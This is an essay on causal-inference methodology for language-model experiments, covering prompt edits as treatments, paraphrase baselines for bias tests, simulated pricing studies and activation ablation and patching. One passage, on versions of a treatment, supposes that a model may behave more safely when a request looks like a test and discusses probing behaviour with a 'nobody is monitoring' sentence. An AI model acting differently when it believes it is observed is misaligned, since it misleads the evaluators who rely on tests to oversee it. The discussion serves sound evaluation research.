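Few researchers who experiment on language models state what they assume about interference. One exception is Panossian (2026), who asks in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* whether the layout of a theory affects the program a model writes from it. Panossian prepared five short accounts based on psychological theories and presented each in two formats with the same core wording. One format was connected prose, and the other, which he calls an intervention contract, split each statement into labelled lines for what to hold fixed, what to change and how the result should move. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned the accounts into small sets of equations. Panossian hypothesized that the labelled format would make the two models' equations behave more alike.

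Panossian arranged the experiment's 320 requests in 16 blocks of 20. Each block had two slots of ten requests, one slot per format, and a single random bit decided which format went in which slot, so the sample size is 16. He took the bits from a public source of random numbers after sealing the plan, so he could not have chosen a convenient assignment. Each block has two possible differences between the formats, one for each value of its bit. The estimand is the midpoint of these two differences, averaged over the 16 blocks. It describes only these blocks, and Panossian rules out any inference to future models, theories, prompts or people.

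The plan registers both parts of SUTVA as assumptions. *No interference between slots* means that a slot's results depend only on its own format. In support, Panossian notes that every request was separate, with no shared conversation or memory across requests. *One version of each renderer* (his word for a format) means that each format was a fixed template, byte-identical in every block. He says the collected data cannot test either assumption, and he states them so that readers who reject them can reject the causal conclusion.

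Sending requests separately does not rule out an effect from how the server batches them, which customers cannot control. This matters little here because sampling at a temperature of 1 would cause much more variation than any rounding differences from batching, and the order of the requests was random. The null hypothesis is Fisher's, under which each slot would give the same result in either format. But even two identical requests would usually give different equations at this temperature, so the hypothesis makes literal sense only if the sampler's noise counts as part of the slot. The significance test doesn't need that interpretation. If the format leaves the output probabilities unchanged, the two slots in a block are interchangeable, and swapping their labels in all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible ways still shows how large a difference chance would produce.

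The hypothesis failed, passing only 19 of the 108 separate checks that Panossian had required it to pass. One score measured how well one model's equations for an account could be matched to the other model's. It stayed between 0.469 and 0.523, where guessing gives about 0.5 and the plan required 0.80. One measure moved in the predicted direction. When the evaluation changed two inputs at once, the two models' equations responded more similarly under the labelled format. The size of that difference depended heavily on the scale of measurement, and on one of the two registered scales it fell below the required minimum. Even a clear success would have left the cause uncertain, because the labels, capital letters, bullets and layout all changed together.

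## Prompt changes as treatments

Most evaluators try to change less of a prompt than Panossian did. In *counterfactual prompting*, they change one factor, such as a patient's gender, keep the rest of the text the same, and compare the answers. They use this to look for bias and to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what drives its answers. On a frozen, deterministic model they can observe both answers, but it is less clear what they have changed.

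A prompt might begin "A 54-year-old man has chest pain. He smokes." A researcher can make the patient a woman by replacing "man" and "He" with "woman" and "She", by shortening the description to "54F", or by naming the patient Maria and removing the other gendered words. The treatment "change the patient's gender" covers all three edits, so the second half of SUTVA requires them to have the same effect.

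### Versions of a treatment

A patient's chance of surviving an operation may depend on which surgeon performs it. In 2009, Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, introduced notation that distinguishes a treatment from the way someone delivers it. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, used it to work out what a study can learn when the versions differ. Write $Y_{t,k}(u)$ for the outcome if unit $u$ receives treatment $t$ in version $k$. The assumption that VanderWeele calls *treatment variation irrelevance* is that

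$$Y_{t,k}(u) = Y_{t,k'}(u)$$

for every unit $u$ and any two versions $k$ and $k'$. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another. The three edits above might all leave the length of the answer unchanged but lead to different diagnoses.

If the assumption fails, there is still an average effect to estimate. Let $K_t$ be the version that a unit would receive under treatment $t$, and $K_c$ the version it would receive under control. The overall effect is

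$$E[Y_{t,K_t}] - E[Y_{c,K_c}],$$

and a randomised trial estimates it even if nobody records who operated. A patient who cannot choose her surgeon may want exactly this number. But the number depends on how often each version occurs. Suppose that making the patient a woman lowers a model's probability of recommending a heart scan by 2 percentage points if the edit swaps nouns and pronouns, lowers it by 8 if the edit writes "54F", and raises it by 1 if the edit uses a name. A study that swaps nouns and pronouns in 80% of its prompts and uses the other edits in 10% each would report a drop of 2.3 points. A study that uses all three equally often would report 3. VanderWeele and Hernán add that a treatment can beat the control on average even though some rarely used version of the control would beat every version of the treatment.

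Without randomisation, the researcher must also adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and its version. VanderWeele and Hernán's example is a health plan that affects whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. The same problem arises if a researcher collects existing medical notes instead of editing them. One hospital might treat mostly women and have staff who write "54F", while another treats mostly men and has staff who write full sentences. The hospital then affects both the patient's gender and the wording. The researcher can avoid this by applying one editing rule to every note.

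With prompts, the version of a treatment comes before the treatment itself, whereas we usually think of someone choosing surgery first and a surgeon afterwards. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a similar case, in which researchers compare people who exercise for at least 30 minutes a day with people who exercise for less. People choose a number of minutes, and the researchers apply the label later. Comparing the labels is then like running a trial that assigns one group durations drawn at random from the longer exercisers and the other group durations drawn at random from the shorter exercisers. Likewise, a language model receives a string of text, and researchers apply the label "female patient" to many such strings. The effect of the label has no definite value until someone specifies how to draw the strings.

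An exact string replacement has a definite effect. VanderWeele (2018) suggests that a hypothetical intervention is unambiguous once its description, together with the state of the world and the laws of nature, fixes one outcome or one distribution of outcomes. For a frozen model, the full prompt, the weights and the sampling settings are enough to do this. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, asks researchers to keep adding detail until no meaningful vagueness remains. For example, whether a drink of water kills depends partly on whether it came from a clean tap or a contaminated pump. An intervention on people can always be described in more detail, but a prompt can be specified completely, down to the last character. However, hardly anyone wants to know the effect of one particular string replacement; they want to know the effect of something broader, such as gender.

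Judea Pearl objected to the new notation in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*. He argues that the consistency rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration when versions of a treatment have side effects. Instead, he thinks researchers should include the side effects in the causal model. For the medical prompt, the model would have one arrow from the edit to the patient's apparent gender and others from the edit to side effects such as how formal the note sounds. This suits networks well because the edit changes several features of the input at once. But researchers have to think of a side effect before they can add it to the model, so both approaches need the same knowledge.

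### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much of an apparent gender effect might come from the change in wording itself. They used 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, keeping only questions that asked for a diagnosis and in which gender was not clinically relevant. When they swapped every gendered word, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead had another model paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% figure does not by itself establish gender bias.

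Bigger edits change more answers, so Yang and colleagues made the paraphrases change about the same share of tokens as the gender swaps. In a separate test on a small Llama model, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the model's answers about whether a patient could manage at home, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. The paraphrasing model had up to 50 tries to come within half a percentage point of the gender swap's share. For a patient whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

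They also used a finer measure than the share of changed answers. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the model's probabilities for the answer options before and after an edit, and let $M$ be their average. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the likeliest answer is still "yes", but the divergence is 0.02. For each prompt $i$, Yang and colleagues subtract the divergence that the paraphrase causes from the divergence that the gender swap causes:

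$$\Delta_i = \text{JSD}_i(\text{swap}) - \text{JSD}_i(\text{paraphrase}).$$

We then use a paired $t$-test to check whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero. Pairing removes differences between easy and borderline cases, as it did when two models answered the same benchmark questions.

The abstract gives the MedQA result for the smaller model only. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion weights changed fewer of its answers, but the gap between the swap and the paraphrase was wider. The intervals in this table are approximations calculated from the published p-values.

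| Model | Changed by gender swap | Changed by paraphrase | Difference (points) | One-sided p-value | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 | 0.272 | −1.8 to 3.4 |
| 70 billion weights | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 | 0.038 | −0.2 to 3.0 |

The divergence measure gives the same pattern, with p-values of 0.285 and 0.016. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, and both include an excess of 3 points, so these results don't show that gender affects only the larger model.

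Yang and colleagues re-examined MedPerturb, a collection of 100 patient cases whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the writing more uncertain, and making it more colourful. Comparing each edit with matched paraphrases on five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple tests, only five were significant, all for colourful writing in the smaller model and none for the gender edits.

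Repeated sampling of the unedited prompt gave a weaker baseline. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than sampling alone would produce, but 12 of those did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Those 12 changes could therefore be responses to rewording in general.

The count of 5 in 120 makes the evidence against a gender effect look stronger than it is, because the tests share the same 100 cases and the five measures overlap. The smaller model also classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so measures based on changed answers had almost no changes to detect on that question. In Yang and colleagues' simulation based on the same cases, two of those measures never detected an effect on that question, however large the simulated effect was.

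The baseline also affected the results. When Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt instead of paraphrasing it, uncertain and colourful writing produced many significant effects, while gender still produced almost none. They attribute the difference to length, because the style edits typically changed more than half the tokens, and even the paraphrasing model usually failed to match edits that large. A paraphrase is also an odd control for a change in style, because it changes the style too. If both edits change the answers, the model may simply be sensitive to style.

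### What a paraphrase baseline can show

Yang and colleagues compare the paraphrase to a placebo because it adds no information about the patient's gender, just as a sugar pill contains none of the drug. But a placebo trial compares averages, such as the share of patients who recover. The share of changed answers ignores the direction of each change, so two edits can change the same number of answers and have very different average effects.

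Suppose a paraphrase changes 141 of 1,000 diagnoses, about half to something more serious and half to something milder. Changing the patients from men to women changes 149, all to something milder. These rates match the 14.1% and 14.9% in the MedQA experiment, but the paraphrase has almost no average effect on severity, while the gender swap makes diagnoses milder on average. Yang and colleagues did not report which way the MedQA answers changed, so the two percentages do not rule out a consistent gender effect.

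The baseline can also hide an effect that has no consistent direction. Suppose that rewording shifts the logarithm of the odds of "yes" by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that gender adds an independent shift with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12.$$

Gender contributes half as much as rewording, but it makes the total only 12% larger. The comparison also assumes that a gender swap disturbs the wording as much as a paraphrase that changes the same number of tokens. Replacing "he" with "she" doesn't change the sentence structure, so it may disturb the wording less. If so, the subtraction underestimates how much of the swap's effect comes from gender.

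Yang and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a null result shows only that the effect is indistinguishable from the baseline, and that some of their paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, which would make the tests too strict. They are less careful about Q-Pain, a study that reported racial disparities in a model's decisions about pain treatment. When they repeated it with GPT-2 Large, they found five significant differences between demographic groups, and paraphrasing also had a significant effect in four of those comparisons. They conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to the prompt. But paraphrasing and race can both have real effects, so finding one does not rule out the other. Comparing the two effects directly gives better evidence, and they did this for two pairs of racial groups in three models. No comparison showed a significantly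 higher rate of refused treatment than the paraphrase baseline, though with only 50 cases the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

Another of their experiments handles direction properly. Bias-in-Bios is a collection of professional biographies, from which they took equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The results below come from 4,472 of these biographies, and a separate set of 1,724 gave similar estimates. Two Qwen models had to say whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The outcome was the log-odds of "professor", and the edit turned men into women and women into men. Writing $\bar\Delta$ for the average change in log-odds relative to the paraphrase, the estimated effect is

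$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\bar\Delta_{\text{to female}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{to male}}\right).$$

Any effect that the two kinds of swap share equally, such as making the text slightly awkward, cancels out. The estimate was −0.49 for the larger model and −0.52 for the smaller. A change of −0.5 multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. However, the models were usually so confident that the gender swap changed the answer only about 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. An evaluator who looked only at changed answers would have called the larger model practically unbiased.

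The two directions of the swap control for each other better than a paraphrase does. The larger model's estimate was again −0.49 when the baseline was an irrelevant added sentence. The paraphrase still helps in judging whether a model is especially sensitive to gender. A model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when someone rewords a sentence is unreliable regardless of how it responds to gender, and a single changed answer after a gender swap is weak evidence of bias.

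If a deterministic model diagnoses a heart attack when a prompt describes "a man" and anxiety when the same prompt describes "a woman", then replacing the word changed the diagnosis in that case. This is true even if a paraphrase also changes the diagnosis. But the paraphrase's effect shows that the diagnosis was easy to change, which makes it less likely that the model generally treats women differently.

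The surrounding text can also change the result of an edit. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg (2025) on moral dilemmas in which models had seemed to prefer saving more lives. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences. Adding more dilemmas in a single format would not reveal this effect. Running the edit in several formats and reporting the spread of results requires more runs, but it tests treatment variation irrelevance instead of assuming it.

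### A price that changes other prices

The pricing experiment in which simulated demand at first rose with price comes from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023). Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a customer and say whether it would buy each of 40 supermarket products. They tried 11 prices per product, from zero to twice the regular price, and sampled 50 answers at each price. They also asked 1,000 people about the same products at random prices. People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases rose and then fell, even excluding the price of zero.

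To find out why, they asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the prompt stated a higher price for the product, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. These are reasonable guesses, because in ordinary shops an expensive product is more likely to have expensive rivals. But an economist who raises one price in an experiment wants everything else to stay the same.

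Gui and Toubia call this confounding. In their view, a simulated customer's past should not depend on the price he sees today. If customers shown high prices have different histories from customers shown low prices, the two groups are not exchangeable.

"Confounding" is the wrong word for the experiment on the model. Gui and Toubia chose every price themselves and tried all 11 for every product, so nothing could have influenced both the price in the prompt and the model's answer. No customer existed before the prompt, so the model's assumptions about his last purchase come after the treatment. In Holland's scheme, a variable that the treatment can change is not a pre-treatment characteristic. Randomisation, which normally removes confounding, would achieve nothing here. Gui and Toubia measured a well-defined effect, that of writing "\$8" instead of "\$5", but it is not the effect of raising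 a price while everything else stays the same.

The treatment is therefore ill defined for the question Gui and Toubia wanted to answer. Their own theoretical argument supports this. They call a way of writing prompts *ambiguous* if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. For example, "The product is priced at \$8" could be used to ask how customers behave when someone sets the price to \$8, $P(Y \mid do(X=8))$, or how they behave in shops where the price happens to be \$8, $P(Y \mid X=8)$. Even a very capable model can't answer both correctly if it gives the same answer to the same prompt. This doesn't prove that the inferred prices caused the strange demand curve. Gui and Toubia asked for the missing details in separate prompts, so the model may not have relied on the same guesses when it generated the purchase decisions.

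An obvious remedy is to state the missing details in the prompt. Gui and Toubia tried this with Coca-Cola, fixing the competitor's price and simulating 500 customers. Unlike real shoppers, the simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than its rival. In another test, they expanded the customers' descriptions from 14 characteristics to 30 by adding psychological traits. The predictions improved at first and then got worse. A researcher surveying people can record a characteristic without mentioning it to them, but with a model she has to include it in the prompt, which is a further treatment.

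Their preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt, which they call *unblinding*. In the new prompt, they explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer did not know this. The average error in predicted purchase rates fell for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Always predicting a purchase rate of 50% would give an error of at most 0.5, so the original GPT-4o-mini simulation was worse than a constant guess.

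It is unclear which part of the new prompt helped. The original prompt cast the model as a customer, while the new one cast it as an expert in predicting customers. The new prompt also gave the lowest and highest possible prices, from which the model could infer the normal price. Any of these changes might have improved the predictions without the model treating the price as random. Testing a prompt that kept the customer role and the price range but didn't mention the randomisation would help to separate these effects.

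Unblinding also helped after further training on the human survey. Gui and Toubia tested this on product categories that they had left out of the training. The average error was 0.134 with the original prompt throughout and 0.113 with the unblinded prompt. When they added an irrelevant dataset of Amazon purchases to the training, the error rose to 0.233 with the original prompt but only to 0.120 with the unblinded one. This fits their explanation that describing where data came from helps a model distinguish experiments from ordinary purchases.

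### Attributes and the words for them

Holland would not count a real patient's race or sex as a treatment, because it is an attribute of the patient. But the patient in a prompt exists only in the text. The unit is the prompt given to the model, and it could just as well have contained "he" or "she", so the words qualify as a treatment under Holland's strictest rule. Imbens and Rubin apply the same reasoning to the ethnicity that a curriculum vitae suggests.

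The conclusion must also be about the words in the prompt. If a model recommends less pain medication for "Maria" than for "Mark", the difference is an effect of the name on the model's output, not an effect of being a woman on anyone's treatment. It may not even be an effect of gender alone, because a name can also suggest age, class and nationality. The Q-Pain cases identified patients by a racial label, pronouns and a name associated with that race, so a difference between two groups could come from any of these or from their combination. A hospital that plans to give the model real notes might care about the combined effect, because these details also appear together in real notes. Testing whether the model uses race itself would require varying them separately.

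Holland's rule, "no causation without manipulation," has many critics. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl bluntly complains that it has become a dogma that forbids people to call sex or race a cause. He sees manipulation as only a convenient way to learn about causal relations, which exist whether or not anyone intervenes. In his view, sex is a cause because other things, such as height and hormone levels, respond to it.

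Pearl's view has some appeal when applied to language models. Suppose that pronouns, names and the abbreviation "54F" all led a network to compute the same internal value, and that the diagnosis depended on this value. It would then be more natural to say that the patient's apparent gender caused the diagnosis than that three strings had three unrelated effects. Holland's rule would allow this, since a researcher can overwrite an internal value as easily as she can edit a prompt. But someone has to find the value and show that all three strings act through it. Similar answers to different wordings are some evidence that they do, and different answers are evidence against it. Until someone has shown this, "the model responds to gender" is a hypothesis about what many string replacements have in common.

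Other critics think that demands for precision go too far, because every treatment ever studied was vague to some degree. This is a good argument against banning the word "effect" from studies of obesity, but a weaker defence of loose claims about prompts, because an evaluator can easily publish the exact strings.

### The model's version and the look of a test

An evaluator who uses a company's model over the internet controls the prompt but may not control the weights. If she requests the model by a general name, the company can replace the model behind that name without telling her. Her treatment is then "send this prompt to whichever model currently has this name", and each update creates another version of that treatment.

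Anesti and colleagues found drift between OpenAI models, and an update during a study can cause a similar problem. An evaluator who runs all her control prompts before the update and all her treated prompts after it may mistake the update's effect for that of the prompt change. Running the two conditions in random order removes this bias, but the resulting estimate averages the effects on the old and new models. Suppose the update comes halfway through the study, and "Check your work" adds 6 points to the old model's accuracy and nothing to the new one's. She would then find an effect of about 3 points, which is wrong for both models. Gui and Toubia avoided the problem by requesting a dated version of GPT-4o-mini, which works for as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

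Versions of a treatment can also differ in how much the prompt resembles a test. Lin warns that personality questionnaires appear word for word on the web, so a model may recognise an item and repeat familiar answers to it. In safety evaluations, a model may behave better when a request looks like a test. "Ask the model for dangerous instructions" would then have two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like an ordinary user's request. Gui and Toubia found that describing the experiment to a model can change its answers considerably, although their unblinded prompts announced the experiment openly and also changed the model's role.

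Suppose a developer adds a safety instruction and measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. When a request looks like a test, the instruction lowers compliance from 20% to 2%. When it doesn't, compliance falls only from 20% to 15%. If 90% of the requests in the evaluation look like tests, the measured effect is

$$0.9 \times 18 + 0.1 \times 5 = 16.7$$

percentage points. If only 10% of users' requests look like tests, the effect in use is 6.3 points. The evaluation measured its own mixture of versions correctly, as the bicycle study did with its hilly rides, and the developer would still be wrong to expect the same benefit after release.

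An edit can also change whether the prompt looks like a test. Suppose an evaluator adds "Nobody is monitoring this conversation" to see how a model behaves without oversight. Real users seldom write this, so the sentence may make the prompt look artificial. The change in behaviour would then combine the model's response to a lack of oversight with its response to an apparent test. A paraphrase baseline would not separate the two, since ordinary rewording does not make a prompt look more like a test. The evaluator could instead write some realistic-looking requests and some that look like tests, add the sentence to half of each kind, and report its effect for each kind. The result would depend on how well the evaluator judged which requests look like tests to the model.

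## Edits to a network's internal activations as treatments

If one value inside the network carried the patient's apparent gender, a researcher could overwrite that value instead of changing the pronouns in the prompt. She pauses the forward pass at a chosen point, replaces an activation $h$ with another value $\tilde{h}$, and runs the remaining layers as usual. If the model is frozen and deterministic, she can see the output for the same prompt with and without the edit.

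"Set neuron 412 in layer 8 to 0 at the last token" is a well-defined treatment because, together with the prompt and the weights, it determines a single output, as an exact string replacement does. "Remove the neuron's contribution" and "change the patient's apparent gender" describe goals that many different edits could count as achieving.

### Removing a component

A component computes an activation $h(x)$ on prompt $x$. An *ablation* is an edit meant to remove the component's contribution. Three kinds are common.

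- *Zero ablation* sets $\tilde{h} = 0$.
- *Mean ablation* sets $\tilde{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} h(x_j)$, the average over $n$ reference prompts.
- *Resampling ablation* sets $\tilde{h} = h(x')$, where $x'$ is a reference prompt drawn at random.

Activation patching also copies a value from another run, $\tilde{h} = h(x_s)$, but the researcher chooses the source prompt $x_s$, usually so that it differs from $x$ in one respect. *Steering* adds a vector to the activation, $\tilde{h} = h(x) + \alpha v$. The direction $v$ is supposed to represent some trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

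Suppose a neuron's activation $h$ affects the output score only through $y = \max(0, h - 3)$, and $h$ is 1, 2 and 9 on three reference prompts. A researcher edits the run on the third prompt, where $h = 9$ and $y = 6$.

| Edit | New $h$ | New $y$ | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Resampling ablation | 1, 2 or 9 | 0, 0 or 6 | −4 on average |
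| Steering by −3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

"Removing the neuron" lowers the score by 6, 5 or 4 points, and all three numbers are correct because each ablation replaces the 9 with something different. Mean and resampling ablation give different results because the output at the average activation differs from the output averaged over the resampled activations. The two results would be the same if $y$ were a straight-line function of $h$.

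Zero ablation removes everything the neuron contributes. Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean over a set of reference prompts, or with its value on one of them, removes only what varies across those prompts. If every reference prompt calls for a name as the next word, a signal meaning "a name comes next" is the same in all of them, so these two edits preserve it. The choice of reference prompts is therefore part of the treatment. The treatment also includes the token positions where the edit applies and the components that receive the new value, since the software can pass that value to every later component or to only one.

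### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much these choices can matter. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections thought to carry out a task. Researchers usually test one by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven earlier works and found that no two were the same.

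They then retested a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 Small for sentences about Mary and John. The original test used mean ablation and measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit alone kept 87% of this difference. The percentage fell when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, although this version matched the original hypothesis most closely. Adding more reference prompts to the mean also raised the percentage.

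The score also depended on whether percentages were calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100%. Calculating percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A score near 100% can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. On single prompts, the real circuit's scores ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of percent.

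The circuit that researchers find can depend on which of these procedures they use, even in a network whose workings are known. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny network whose weights a program had compiled from known instructions. At each position in a text, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the characters' positions. This connection appears unnecessary under resampling from another text, which leaves the positions unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which erases them. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network because they searched by resampling, while the supposedly correct answer assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

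Miller and colleagues also conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to an ablation. Aspirin, similarly, has an effect only relative to some alternative. A researcher can use zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, or mean ablation if they take that for granted. Later work has found a similar dependence. For example, Asiaee's full and simplified digit networks agreed much less often when the evaluator replaced more units at a time.

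### States that no input produces

Mean ablation set the neuron to 4, a value it didn't have on any of the three prompts. Many edits put a network into a state that no prompt would produce.

This is a failure of positivity, the requirement that every condition have some chance of occurring. If $h = 4$ never occurs in ordinary runs, then records of those runs, however many, contain no evidence about what the network does at 4. The researcher gets around this by setting $h$ to 4 herself and observing the result, so the effect is real.

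It may still reveal little about normal operation. A physiologist who injects fifty times the natural level of a hormone measures a genuine effect of that dose, but may not learn what the hormone does in a healthy person. To see how this can happen in a network, suppose the neuron in the example also affects the output in a second way:

$$y = \max(0, h - 3) - 10\max(0, 1 - h).$$

The second term is zero whenever $h$ is at least 1, as it is on all three prompts, but it subtracts 10 points at $h = 0$. Zero ablation now lowers the score by 16 points instead of 6. The extra 10 points come from a response that never occurs when the network runs undisturbed on these prompts, so the 16-point drop greatly overstates the neuron's usual contribution.

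Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such states are hard to avoid, even when every number in the edit comes from a real run. Suppose a network's natural states, described by two activations, fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Both $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are natural states. Patching the first activation of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Given enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the activation axes. The researchers also tested three popular editing methods, and each produced states that differed from natural ones by more than chance would explain.

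They call a divergence *harmless* if it doesn't affect anything that matters to the claim. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result. A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, as in the second term above, or changes behaviour that the test doesn't measure. The same edit can be harmless to a claim about the final output and pernicious to a claim about an intermediate layer. As a partial remedy, they trained edits with an added penalty for leaving the natural range. In a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. Staying closer to natural states makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

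A researcher can avoid the problem by replacing a whole layer, at every token position, with its values on another prompt of the same length. The rest of the run is then identical to the other prompt's run, so the edit has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this equivalence in *Whose Effect Is It?*. But the edit doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the layer, because everything in the layer changes at once.

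Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, tries to suppress only some neurons while keeping the network's state natural. The method gradually changes the input until the chosen neurons fall silent, passing each new input through the unchanged network, so that every state along the way is one that some input produces. But this makes the treatment a change of input, which also affects neurons that the chosen ones cannot influence. In one small network, the method links a neuron in the second layer to two neurons in the first, in both directions. Signals travel only forward, so the backward links cannot be effects of the second-layer neuron and arise because the neurons change together when the input changes.

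If two neurons always rise and fall together on real inputs, a researcher cannot both isolate the effect of one and keep the network in a natural state. Changing one alone creates a state that no real input produces.

### A direction that works without carrying the signal

Researchers often doubt that single neurons are the right thing to edit, because one concept may involve many neurons. They therefore patch a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the edit is

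$$\tilde{h} = h(x) + \big[v \cdot h(x_s) - v \cdot h(x)\big]\,v,$$

which replaces the activation's component along $v$ with its value on the source prompt and leaves the rest alone. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds $v$ by training. It adjusts the direction until patching along it produces the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed without touching the part of the network that does the work. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs

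$$y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Suppose a network computes hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ from an input $x$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The input affects the output only through $h_3$, because $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would affect the output but it is always 0. Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $4 + 1 = 5$. The network would give the same output for an input of 5, although the patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The patch uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to set $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces.

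Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which of two names comes first in a sentence, so that patching it would make the model favour the wrong name. They ran one search on the neurons of the eighth layer's *MLP*, a block that processes each token position separately, and another on the *residual stream*, the running total that every component reads from and adds to. A score of 100% means the patch removes the model's preference for the right name.

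| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

When Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the MLP direction that later layers cannot read, most of its effect disappears. Replacing the activations of all the MLP's neurons, including any record of name order, slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer. They conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine. They also find effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the method would find one whether or not the layer had learned anything about names.

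### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as a genuine case. The part of its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject $h_3$ too.

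This argument depends on the length of $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which is about 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, so Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse, but it actually reduces it. The rescaled vector points along the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so patching along it transfers the entire output and gives 5. The readable part of the "illusory" direction points the same way and also gives 5. Both directions therefore pass the rescaled test, so we can't use this tiny network to judge whether the test is good.

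Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so patching one of them matters if it removes nearly half the preference for the right name, even if it can't change the answer alone. On a typical prompt, GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would bring this to about 6.5 to 1. Both descriptions are fair, because confidence falls a lot but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may work only for that pair.

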